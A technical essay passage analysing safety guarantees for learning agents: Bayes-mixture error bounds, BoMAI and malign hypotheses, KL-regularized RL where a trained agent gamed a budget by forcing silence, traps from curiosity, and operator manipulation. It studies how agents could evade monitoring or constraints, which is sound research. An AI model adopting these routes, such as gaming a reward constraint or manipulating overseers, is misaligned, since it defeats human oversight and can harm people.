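| Weighted majority, deterministic world | mistakes | $\log_2(1/w)$ | 10 | 1,000 |
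| Top model, deterministic world | mistakes | $1/w-1$ | 1,023 | about $10^{301}$ |
| Mixture, world with chance | sum of squared errors | $\ln(1/w)$ | 6.9 | 693 |
| Top model, world with chance | sum of squared errors | $21/w$ | 21,504 | about $2\times10^{302}$ |

The last row is Poland and Hutter's main result about a predictor that picks the top model and uses its prediction. They also show that the bound can't be improved in general, except for its constant factor. In one of their examples, there are 1,024 models with equal weights. One correctly predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts ones up to a different step and zeros from then on. If ties always go to the model that is about to switch, the top model is wrong 1,023 times in a row. A majority vote makes at most one mistake, when only two models are left.

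The mixture's errors in this example grow until step 1,023 and then stop entirely. At the first step only one model in 1,024 predicts a zero, so the mixture's error is about 0.001. As models drop out, the next one to switch has a larger share of the remaining weight, and the error reaches 0.5 at step 1,023.

In another example, the top model has a large total for a less worrying reason. The truth is a fair coin, and the rivals are coins with smaller and smaller biases, all with equal weight. With a million rivals, the top model's squared errors add up to at least 11,900, while the mixture's add up to less than 14. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* also concludes that the exponentially larger bound is sharp in general. But in this example the squared error falls roughly like $1/n$ over an enormous number of flips, which Poland and Hutter call tolerable.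 They call a case critical when the error stays large for about $1/w$ steps. Both kinds of case can produce equally large totals, so Poland and Hutter doubt that the total is the right measure of how fast a predictor learns.

Earlier work rules out the critical case for independent, identically distributed observations, provided the prior weights fall off quickly enough. In 2005 it was an open question whether a similar result holds more generally. The 1,024 sequences show that some extra assumption is necessary.

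For BoMAI, the penalty on memory makes the gap between the two bounds enormous. With the settings from the earlier example, the truth's weight was about $2^{-1{,}008{,}000}$. A mixture with this prior has a total error bound of about 699,000 nats, which is large, but a computer could get through that many errors. The bound for the top model is more than $2^{1{,}008{,}000}$. BoMAI can't switch to the mixture because its safety theorem is about a single benign model, and the mixture always gives some weight to models that aren't benign.

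An agent also has to predict more than one step ahead. Hutter shows that, in the deterministic case, looking $h$ steps ahead multiplies the limits by $h$, because a forecast may be wrong only in its last symbol, and the predictor then makes $h$ wrong forecasts before the first error shows. A similar factor appears in the bounds for worlds with chance. (Hutter's summary states these bounds for plain errors, but the proofs it cites are about squared errors, and the coin with the 51.86% rival is a counterexample to the plain version.) An agent that plans 1,000 steps at a time therefore has a limit 1,000 times as large.

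### Errors still to come

After a million steps without trouble, an operator may want to know how much more error the bound allows. One answer uses the fact that, after any history $h$, the predictor is still a Bayes mixture, with the current credibilities in place of the prior weights. The same derivation then limits the expected future total to $\ln\big(1/w(\mu\mid h)\big)$, where $w(\mu\mid h)$ is the truth's current credibility. Once the truth has half of the credibility, this limit is 0.69 nats, which allows about 35 more steps with an error of at least 0.1.

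The remaining budget can also grow if chance events lower the truth's credibility. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this credibility ever falls below a hundredth of the truth's prior weight is at most 1%. So with at least 99% probability, a budget that starts at 693 nats never exceeds 698.

The operator can't look up the true model's credibility without knowing which model is true. Good performance isn't a reliable sign that this credibility is high either. A malign hypothesis that has matched the true model's predictions for a million steps has lost no credibility relative to it, so the bound on total error still leaves room for the error the hypothesis will eventually cause.

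Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, study the same question for the universal prior. They write $K(\mu)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution, and $K(\mu\mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the data $x$. If the data already contain most of the information about the truth, $K(\mu\mid x)$ is small, and one would expect few further errors. Their first theorem confirms this with an extra term. After $l$ observations $x$, the expected future KL total is at most

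$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(l)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $l$.

The new bound can be much tighter than Solomonoff's. Suppose every observation in a sequence is the same random-looking picture, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour. Describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows errors in proportion to that number. But anyone who had seen the picture once or twice would expect it again, and after one observation the new bound allows only a constant amount of further error.

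Chernov and colleagues prove that the term $K(l)$ can't be removed, even though it is at most about $2\log_2 l$ plus a constant. Their example is a sequence of $l$ zeros followed by ones forever. After the zeros, $K(\mu\mid x)$ is tiny, because a program given the data can count the zeros to find where the switch comes. A predictor can't do this, because nothing it has seen indicates which zero will be the last. For a typical $l$ of around a million, the universal mixture gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million or less, so its prediction at that step is almost certainly wrong.

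So a long, uneventful history can make the next error worse. The bound on total error still holds, since the predictor makes about one serious error in this example, but that error can come arbitrarily late and the predictor can be very confident when it makes it.

A second difficulty is bad luck. Suppose a fair coin happens to land heads 1,000 times in a row. By then the universal mixture has moved almost all its weight to "always heads", so its probability for the next flip is off by about 0.5. Chernov and colleagues show that every computable distribution that gives each finite sequence a positive probability has misleading histories of this kind. These histories barely affect Solomonoff's bound, because the bound is an average and they are very unlikely, but an agent that encounters one still predicts badly.

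The second main theorem in the paper deals with both difficulties. It replaces $K(l)$ with a term that depends on how untypical the history is, measured in bits by $\log_2(P_\xi(x)/P_\mu(x))$. For an unlucky history, the credibility argument above would add the full number of bits to the bound, but Chernov and colleagues add only the length of the shortest program for that number, which is roughly its logarithm. They also replace $K(\mu\mid x)$ with a stricter measure that prevents a program from using information contained in the length of the history. For typical histories, the resulting bound doesn't grow with $l$.

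An operator cannot use these results to tell whether step 1,000,001 is safe, because the terms depend on the unknown truth and no algorithm computes $K$. Chernov and colleagues say that universality rules out useful statements about accuracy at particular times. With 10,000 independent observations from one simple source, a statistician can expect an accuracy of around one percentage point, because the error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. No such rule holds for the universal prior, because it includes models that change their behaviour at step 10,001.

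### What the total leaves out

All of these bounds limit prediction errors, which are not the same as harm. Hutter also bounds loss. If the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1, and a predictor that knows the truth would lose nothing, the mixture loses at most $2\ln(1/w)$ in total, or about 1,386 for $w=2^{-1000}$. If the informed predictor would lose a total of $L$, the mixture's extra loss is at most $2\ln(1/w)+2\sqrt{L\ln(1/w)}$.

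This suits a weather forecaster or a small investor. But Hutter assumes that decisions don't influence the environment, whereas an agent's decisions do, and a single harmful one could use up the budget. The scale from 0 to 1 also has to include the worst outcome. If 1 stands for a fatal accident, a limit of 1,386 doesn't rule one out.

Rare dangers are a particular problem because ignoring them adds little to the total squared error. Suppose that each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident, and that a rival with nearly all the weight gives it zero probability. The mixture's error is 0.001 per step, so no step counts as an error of 0.1 or more, and the squared errors over 1,000 steps add up to only 0.001. But an agent that ignores the risk has a 63% chance of dying within those 1,000 steps. The KL total does reflect the danger, though mostly through the large logarithmic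 penalty when the accident happens.

The mixture can also overestimate a danger. In one of Hutter's examples, the true chance of a certain event at step $t$ is $\tfrac12t^{-3}$, and a rival gives $\tfrac12t^{-2}$. As long as the event doesn't occur, the difference between the mixture's probability and the true one goes to zero, but the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit. This could make a cautious agent avoid something harmless.

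The bounds are also on-policy, meaning they average over the histories that the agent's own actions produce. For example, an agent might face a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. The agent gives most of its weight to a model in which the right lever destroys the machine, but in the true model that lever gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore pulls the left lever forever. Its predictions about that lever are perfect, so it uses none of the error the bound allows, and it never corrects its mistake about the right lever.

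Hutter's paper on the top model shows that, for any fixed policy, the model's estimate of future reward converges to the true value. But Hutter warns that following whichever policy the model ranks highest is often a bad idea, because such an agent doesn't explore properly. The estimates are reliable only for the policy that produced the data, and to choose a policy, the agent has to compare it with others it hasn't tried.

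If a malign hypothesis leads the agent to cause harm by making a false prediction about an action, Christiano's argument about trial and error applies, and Solomonoff's bound limits the total prediction error. But the agent has to take the harmful action before it can learn that the prediction was false.

### When a small budget excludes too little

The same arithmetic causes trouble in a popular method for keeping agents safe. Designers often don't trust a reward function enough to let an agent maximize it freely, so they also make the agent stay close to a "base policy" that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this method as standard for leading language models. Their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, examines what happens when the base policy is a Bayes mixture.

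The designer limits the total KL(agent‖imitator) over the agent's lifetime. If the imitator were an exact copy of a trusted human, this would be a strong safeguard, because the divergence would be infinite if the agent gave any probability to an action the human would never take. When the imitator is learned, Solomonoff's bound limits KL(human‖imitator). For safety the designer needs a limit on KL(agent‖human), and neither of the other two limits implies one.

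Suppose the human never presses a certain button, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. While the human is acting, this mistake adds only 0.001 nats per step to the imitator's error. An agent that presses the button with certainty diverges from the imitator by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the human is infinite.

The main theorem in the paper shows how cheap such behaviour can be when something new happens. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, $E$ an event that has never happened before, and $v$ any value below the best achievable one. When $E$ occurs, there is a policy $\pi$ with an expected utility above $v$ and, in bits,

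$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,P_\xi(h)\big).$$

Here $d$ is a constant, and the last term is the complexity of a number that the search for $\pi$ needs as an input.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take every model of the human and make a second version that behaves exactly like the original until $E$ happens and then follows $\pi$. The second version's program is longer by $\Delta$, the number of bits on the right-hand side, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions before $E$, so data can't change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture therefore predicts that the human will now follow $\pi$, and the agent can follow $\pi$ while diverging from the mixture by at most $\Delta$ bits. The same inequality that Solomonoff's bound uses to show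 that the mixture can't rule out the truth also shows that it can't rule out a simple and possibly disastrous policy.

The theorem holds however safely the human behaved, and the amount of training data does not appear in it. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so $E$ has to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

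Whether this is a problem for a given budget depends on $d$. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But a budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and that code would be far longer in an ordinary programming language. So the theorem shows that some fixed budget is unsafe and that more data won't do much to fix it, but not that a budget as tight as 20 nats is unsafe.

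They also ran an experiment with small budgets. A language model, Mixtral, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a trained agent took over the teacher's side. The agent received more reward when a second model rated the student's replies as more positive. Over each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for departing from the original Mixtral.

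With 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to lead to an empty reply, which the rating model scores as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit into the conversation. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few messages. Once the transcript showed repeated silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the total. With 10 nats, the agent could not force the student to stay silent, but it used nearly all of them trying, with moderate success.

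GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the 20-nat teacher to the original Mixtral in 11.3% of pairs, and the 10-nat teacher to the original in 15.3%. It preferred the 20-nat teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 17.7% of pairs. It judged the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the original in 4% of pairs.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behaviour that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the human data than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. Nobody can measure the divergence from the people who wrote the training text, so this is an estimate.

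Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but did not reduce the problem. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The divergence occurs at the switch, so a low average per token does not prevent the switch.

The experiment is small, with one task, one reward, and three agents each at 20 and 10 nats, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth at 10 that had learned too little. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayes mixture, and silence is far less serious than catastrophe. They also acknowledge that they didn't test one link in their argument, that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons. They did find that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour for a small one-off penalty, and the proof relies on the same mechanism.

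A different distance measure would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that if the designer limits the total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently credible model of the human. As long as the true model is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so a limit on KL(agent‖imitator) is also a limit on KL(agent‖human). When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the missing probability the agent has to stop and ask for help.

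## What one early deviation can do

A single deviation can be fatal even if an agent satisfies both a limit guarantee and a total-error bound. An example with only two models shows why an agent makes such an error and how much of the allowed error it uses.

### A fatal error within the budget

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. At each step it can leave a valve closed, for a reward of 0.4, or open it. In the true model, opening the valve always causes an explosion that kills the workers and gives a reward of 0. The agent's only other model is a malign hypothesis. The two make the same predictions except at step 10,001, when the malign hypothesis predicts that opening the valve will be harmless and earn a reward of 1. Its program is four bits shorter, so it starts with 16 times the weight of the true model, or 16/17 against 1/17.

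The agent leaves the valve closed for 10,000 steps. Both models predict the results equally well, so their credibilities don't change. At step 10,001 the mixture gives a 94% chance that opening the valve will earn a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.94 for opening it and 0.4 for leaving it closed, so the agent opens the valve and the plant explodes.

| Step | Truth's credibility before the step | Mixture's probability for what happens | KL loss (nats) | Total so far |
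|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1/17 | same as the truth's | 0 | 0 |
| 10,001 | 1/17 | 1/17 | ln 17, or 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 10,002 onwards | 1 | same as the truth's | 0 | 2.83 |

Solomonoff's bound limits the total KL loss to $\ln(1/w)$, which here is $\ln 17$. The agent incurs all of this loss on one step and will never make another error. Its average loss up to the explosion is about 0.0003 nats per step.

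The agent could not have learned sooner that the malign hypothesis was wrong. Bayes' rule lowers a model's credibility when an outcome contradicts it, and the first such outcome is the explosion. A malign hypothesis need not make any harmless errors before a catastrophic one. If this one had, the agent could have learned from them safely. Five earlier observations, each given a probability of 50% by the malign hypothesis and 100% by the true one, would have turned the malign hypothesis's 16-to-1 lead into a 2-to-1 deficit, and the agent would have left the valve closed.

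An agent that plans with the whole mixture has some protection that an agent using only the top model lacks. The mixture gives the explosion a 6% probability. If the agent's reward for an explosion were below −9.2 instead of 0, it would leave the valve closed. An agent that plans with only the top model ignores the 6% and opens the valve however large the penalty is.

### False predictions about actions not taken

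This protection fails if the malign hypothesis also predicts that *leaving the valve closed* at step 10,001 will cause an explosion. Each model then predicts an explosion from one of the two actions, and the agent assigns odds of 16 to 1 that the closed valve is the dangerous one. It therefore opens the valve, no matter how large the penalty. The extra prediction is false, but it doesn't count against the hypothesis because the agent never sees what would have happened if it had left the valve closed.

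A model can even steer an agent without making any false predictions about the actions the agent takes. A reader described such a model in the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. It predicts the correct reward for every action the human mentor might take and for one other action, which must be at least as good as the mentor's best. It predicts a reward of zero for everything else. BoMAI then chooses that other action and receives exactly the predicted reward. If the action has harmful effects outside the room, BoMAI can cause them in every episode while the model's total prediction error stays at zero. The reader thought such a model could plausibly remain top-ranked forever.

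Cohen replied that if the model picks out the action because of its effects on the outside world, the model is not benign and the assumption about computing resources rules it out, and that if it picks the action for some other reason, the model is benign. This answer is consistent with the theorem but depends entirely on the assumption. Christiano's argument about trial and error doesn't help, because BoMAI never tries anything that would reveal the error. Christiano had noted in the same thread that a bad model can do harm by predicting low rewards for actions that the agent doesn't take. The mentor's exploration limits this harm, but only for the actions that the mentor takes.

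### When a limit on error is also a limit on harm

If the harm from any single error is bounded, a bound on the number of errors also bounds the total harm. Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* defines the harm from one step in terms of expected utility. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if an AI system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves correctly at every later step. If the correct output is $y^*_t$ and the actual output is $y_t$, the harm from that step is $U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)$. This definition attributes all the lasting consequences of an action to the step that caused them, so the harms add up to the difference in expected utility between the actual run and a run without errors.

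Now suppose that no step can do more harm than $\rho$, and that the expected number of deviations is at most $C$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big)\Big]\le \rho\,C.$$

If $C$ is 20 and the worst possible error costs £100, the expected total harm is at most £2,000. If the worst error destroys a plant worth £1 billion, the limit is £20 billion, which is more than there is to lose. This calculation gives no limit if a single error can do unlimited harm.

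Christiano's own target is a bound for systems that people keep retraining. If a system makes $T$ decisions, each can do at most $\rho$ of harm, and new data take $k$ steps to affect its behaviour, then its utility should fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times $\rho k\sqrt T$. For a million decisions, a maximum harm of £1 per decision and a delay of 100 steps, this is £100,000 times the constant. Christiano points out that the bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

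A cap on each step isn't enough if nobody can measure the harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world step by step if people didn't understand where the steps were leading.

Without a cap, the usual guarantees for standard learning algorithms can become too weak to be useful. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options. Ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe gives a reward of about $-10^{20}$. The usual bound on the learner's losses is proportional to the range of possible rewards, so it contains a factor of $10^{20}$, which makes it far too large to be useful over a million rounds.

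The proposed remedy is to cap the loss the algorithm has to consider, and to make the cap hold by checking risky choices. In a checking step, the learner sees how dangerous its choice would have been but doesn't suffer the consequences. The resulting bound no longer depends on how bad a catastrophe is. But the learner needs a reasonable overestimate of how often it should check, and at least one option must always be safe. The learner also needs a way to observe a danger without experiencing it, such as a simulation.

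Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the cap altogether. In each round their agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts. Acting earns at most 1, but the reward can fall without limit as situations get further from the familiar ones. They consider distributions of situations in which the average distance is infinite because extreme situations aren't rare enough to keep it finite. For any such distribution, they construct rewards under which every algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret (the shortfall from the best possible choices) in that round alone. Abstaining for the first ten rounds doesn't help, because the same argument then applies to the eleventh.

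### Reversible and irreversible harm

In the chemical plant every reward is between 0 and 1, but one action can reduce the agent's total reward by far more than 1. Suppose the agent has a lifetime of a million steps and gets no more reward after the explosion at step 10,001. It loses 0.4 in each of the remaining 990,000 steps, or 396,000 in total. If the explosion had hurt nobody and workers could repair the plant in 100 steps, the agent would lose 40 from the same error. The KL loss is $\ln 17$ in both cases. Liaw and Plaut explain that bounded rewards limit the harm sufficiently only when each choice has no effect on later ones. When actions change the state of the world, theorists usually add a second assumption, such as periodic resets or the ability to reach any state from any other.

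A bound on total error is useful when the harm is reversible. If an agent makes twenty errors and each takes a day to repair, the repairs take twenty days in total, even if the agent runs for centuries. Cohen and colleagues treat BoMAI's wrong but convincing answers as reversible harm. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team of operators goes back into the room knowing more about the problem and better able to judge the next answer. The team gets a new proposal, and in the next episode it asks for the best argument that the new proposal will fail.

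Adding up errors is the wrong calculation when harm is irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead define a round's payoff as the probability that no catastrophe happens during it, and multiply the payoffs together to score an agent. For example, one agent might have a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds, while another has a 100% chance in 999 rounds and no chance in the remaining one. Both agents' payoffs add up to 999, but the product is about 37% for the first agent and zero for the second.

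Accurate average predictions don't solve the problem either. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes two environments where an agent can reach its goal by a short crossing or a detour. The average predictions are the same in both, but only one has a crossing that sometimes leads to a state with no way out. A planner that considers only the averages acts the same way in both environments, so it makes the wrong choice in at least one.

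Experiments with small simulated problems show how much depends on the prior. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), some Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly treated the world as mostly safe repeatedly chose a high-reward option that contained a trap, and had high catastrophe rates. Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random in proportion to its credibility and acting on it, reduced their losses only slightly.

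### Persuasion that outlasts the episode

Reversible harm to an operator can become irreversible harm to other people if the operator spreads damaging ideas outside the room, as Wei Dai feared. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai put the probability above 90% that hypnosis or something like it is the best way for the agent to earn reward, if episodes and answers are long enough. Wei Dai was less worried about literal hypnosis than about a world view that implies people should be very generous to the AI, or a series of answers that feel extremely insightful. The feared result was a permanent limit on what humanity can achieve, rather than extinction.

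Cohen compared the worry to the question of whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That question was reasonable because the temperatures were unprecedented, and BoMAI might likewise produce unprecedented mental states in its operator. But nobody had designed the explosion to burn the atmosphere, and BoMAI wouldn't be choosing its words for their effects outside the room. If an operator did come out hypnotized, people could change the setup, for example by having a second operator watch the first through a partition and end the episode at any sign of trouble.

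Wei Dai objected that repeated repairs increase the danger. Suppose that 1% of the ways to manipulate an operator are catastrophic. If people abandon the design after the first successful manipulation, the risk is 1%. If they block that method and try again, and the agent finds a new method each time, the risk over 50 rounds is about 39%. Cohen still saw no reason to expect any of the methods to be catastrophic. This supports a figure much lower than 1%, but any such risk recurs after each repair.

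None of the theorems so far limits how often the agent can manipulate the operator, because manipulation need not involve any deviation. In a perfectly accurate and benign model of the room, some messages may persuade the operator to enter a high reward. An agent that plans with this model will send them, even after the limit guarantee takes effect. Wei Dai suggested restricting the number of exchanges per episode and the length of the answers.

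### Guarantees that remain true after a catastrophe

Suppose that after the explosion at the chemical plant, the sensors are dead and the reward is zero whatever the agent does. A stream of zeros is easy to predict, and no action is better than any other, so the agent never deviates again. The limit guarantee holds with $t_0=10{,}001$, and the agent would look perfect to anyone who saw only its later record.

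A person has to start each of BoMAI's episodes. If someone still does so after a catastrophe, the theorem can remain true whatever has happened outside the room. If nobody does, the run stops, and a theorem about infinitely many episodes implies nothing about it.

As Christiano told Wei Dai, the theorem is consistent with simulated aliens causing trouble any finite number of times. That number depends on how large a lead the malign hypothesis starts with and how quickly it loses that lead. Suppose accidents at the plant are reversible and the agent uses only the top model. This time, at each of several steps, the malign hypothesis gives a 50% chance that opening the valve will earn a reward of 1. The expected reward of 0.5 is still better than 0.4, so the agent opens the valve each time. Each accident only halves the 16-to-1 lead, so the hypothesis causes four accidents before it is level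 with the truth. The mixture's total KL loss over the four accidents would be 2.14 nats, less than for the single explosion.

Wei Dai, who had suggested that the speed of convergence might be only of academic interest, also asked whether the paper mentioned the assumption that nothing bad happens in the meantime. Cohen thought it did not. Wei Dai suggested that people actually need either a guarantee that every episode is benign, which would be a lifetime guarantee, or a bound on the utility they could lose, which requires something like Christiano's cap on harm.

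Whether the speed matters depends on how dangerous each malign episode is. If a single episode is almost certain to be fatal, it makes almost no difference whether there would have been 20 or 1,000. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, 20 of them carry a total risk of about 18%, and 1,000 carry more than 99.99%. A bound on the number of episodes would then be very useful, but the limit guarantee doesn't provide one.

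### Curiosity and traps

The agent in the chemical plant fell into a trap because it believed a false prediction. Other agents fall into traps because their designers wanted a guarantee of good performance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve in the environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$. "Value" here means expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

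$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Both values are measured from the agent's current situation, so once an agent is in a trap, the best possible policy does badly too and the gap disappears. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that enters Hell still counts as successful by this standard, because every action there is equally good.

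Although the standard allows any mistake, Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting it in every computable environment requires so much exploration that the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to a value that approaches the maximum of 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable kind of situation from which a certain computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. The theorem states that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. A similar result holds for the weaker kind of optimality.

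One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if this event becomes inaccessible to it, because a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost a great many abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction.

The proof shows that the agent has to try every course of action infinitely often if it has repeated opportunities to do so. Suppose it tries one of these, such as holding the valve open for ten steps, exactly three times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth attempt, after which the reward is maximal forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent would have the same experiences in both environments, so it would also stop after three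 attempts in the second. It would then never get the maximal reward, and by the No Heaven assumption, nothing else it does would earn close to that much, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

The same argument works for 300 attempts or any other finite number, so the agent must make infinitely many. If every attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 0.7%, and the chance of survival goes to zero as the attempts continue.

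The imaginary environment resembles the malign hypothesis about the valve. It matches all the evidence so far, and its false prediction is about something the agent hasn't done yet. An agent that maximizes expected reward can dismiss such a hypothesis if it is implausible enough. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually has to test it, and then has to test the next one, which predicts that paradise begins one attempt later. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would let him fly. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a lot by not knowing.

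The result applies to the three best-known agents with this guarantee, even without the No Heaven assumption. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action giving 0 forever, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, so it is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, and the agent gives up. In some environments it will miss large rewards, but given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable.

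The theorem covers only agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. A designer who rules out sudden paradises can build an agent that explores less, though it will fail if one of the excluded environments is the true one. The theorem is also a limit result and gives no time of death, so an agent that explores more and more rarely might survive for a very long time. BoMAI avoids the problem by leaving exploration to its mentor and accepting a weaker guarantee, that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would.

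### The case for limit results

A limit guarantee does rule out one kind of failure, an incentive that never goes away. If BoMAI used non-benign models in infinitely many episodes, and each of these episodes had at least a 1% chance of ending in disaster whatever had happened before, a disaster would be certain to happen eventually, for the same reason that the curious agent eventually dies. If there are only finitely many such episodes, there is some chance of avoiding disaster forever.

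Some designs would not be safe even in the limit. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward, simply because it maximizes reward. AIXI would become more dangerous as it learned about the world, whereas BoMAI is supposed to lose its dangerous incentives as it learns. Still, neither design comes with a guarantee about its first thousand steps.

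Cohen and colleagues also defend their theorem as a step towards stronger ones. They knew of no other algorithm for general intelligence that had been proven to become unambitious even eventually. They compare BoMAI to minimax, an idealized method that searches every line of play in a game. Nobody can run minimax for chess, but it had to exist before anyone could conceive of a program like AlphaZero. Their lemma about heavy models supports this defence, since Ville's inequality gives a lifetime guarantee for the same models.

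In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano questioned whether an algorithm's behaviour in the limit is a good guide to its earlier behaviour. An algorithm might become safe in the limit only because it ends up using models too slow to run in practice. Its behaviour in the limit would then be little guide to any agent that people could build. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think that BoMAI's safety depended on a shift to such slow models. The published proof partly supports Christiano's doubt, though, because modelling a room with a person in it as accurately as the proof requires would take an enormous amount of computation.

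## How long the unprotected period may last

Christiano supported this doubt about limits with a calculation. The first version of BoMAI's prior, from early 2019, penalized models for computing time instead of memory. He estimated that the penalty would begin to help after a finite number of episodes, but no computer will ever calculate that number.

### The lookup table

In that version, a model's weight included a factor $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ was the number of computation steps the model needed per episode. The rest of the weight depended on the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the model's Turing machine, but not on how long that program took to run.

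In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano supposed that the intended model, which must simulate the operator for a whole episode, needs at least $10^{15}$ steps, and that $\beta$ is below 0.999. The penalty then divides the model's weight by at least $e^{10^{12}}$, which has the same effect as adding 1.4 trillion bits to its program.

A rival can avoid nearly all of this penalty. Its program contains the same physics, plus an instruction to precompute the predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and write them into the machine's rules as a lookup table. The finished machine only looks up answers, so it takes very few steps per episode. The extra instruction adds a few bits to the program's length, plus however many it takes to specify $N$.

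A short program can specify an enormous $N$. For example, one line of code can define $10^{10^{10}}$, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The largest number that a program of $n$ bits can print before it stops is called a busy beaver number, $BB(n)$, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. (A related version counts the most steps a Turing machine can take before it halts, which is 47,176,870 for machines with two symbols and five states.) The table stays ahead of the intended model as long as some $N$ that covers the current episode can be specified in less than about a trillion bits. Christiano therefore concluded that the intended model overtakes the table only after $BB(10^{12})$ episodes.

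A program can precompute a table of true predictions, which does no harm in itself, but it can just as easily precompute the predictions of the memory-cell model. Both tables are fast, so a penalty on computing time can't separate them, and their ranking depends only on program length. Christiano expected this to last until "long after the agent becomes incredibly smart".

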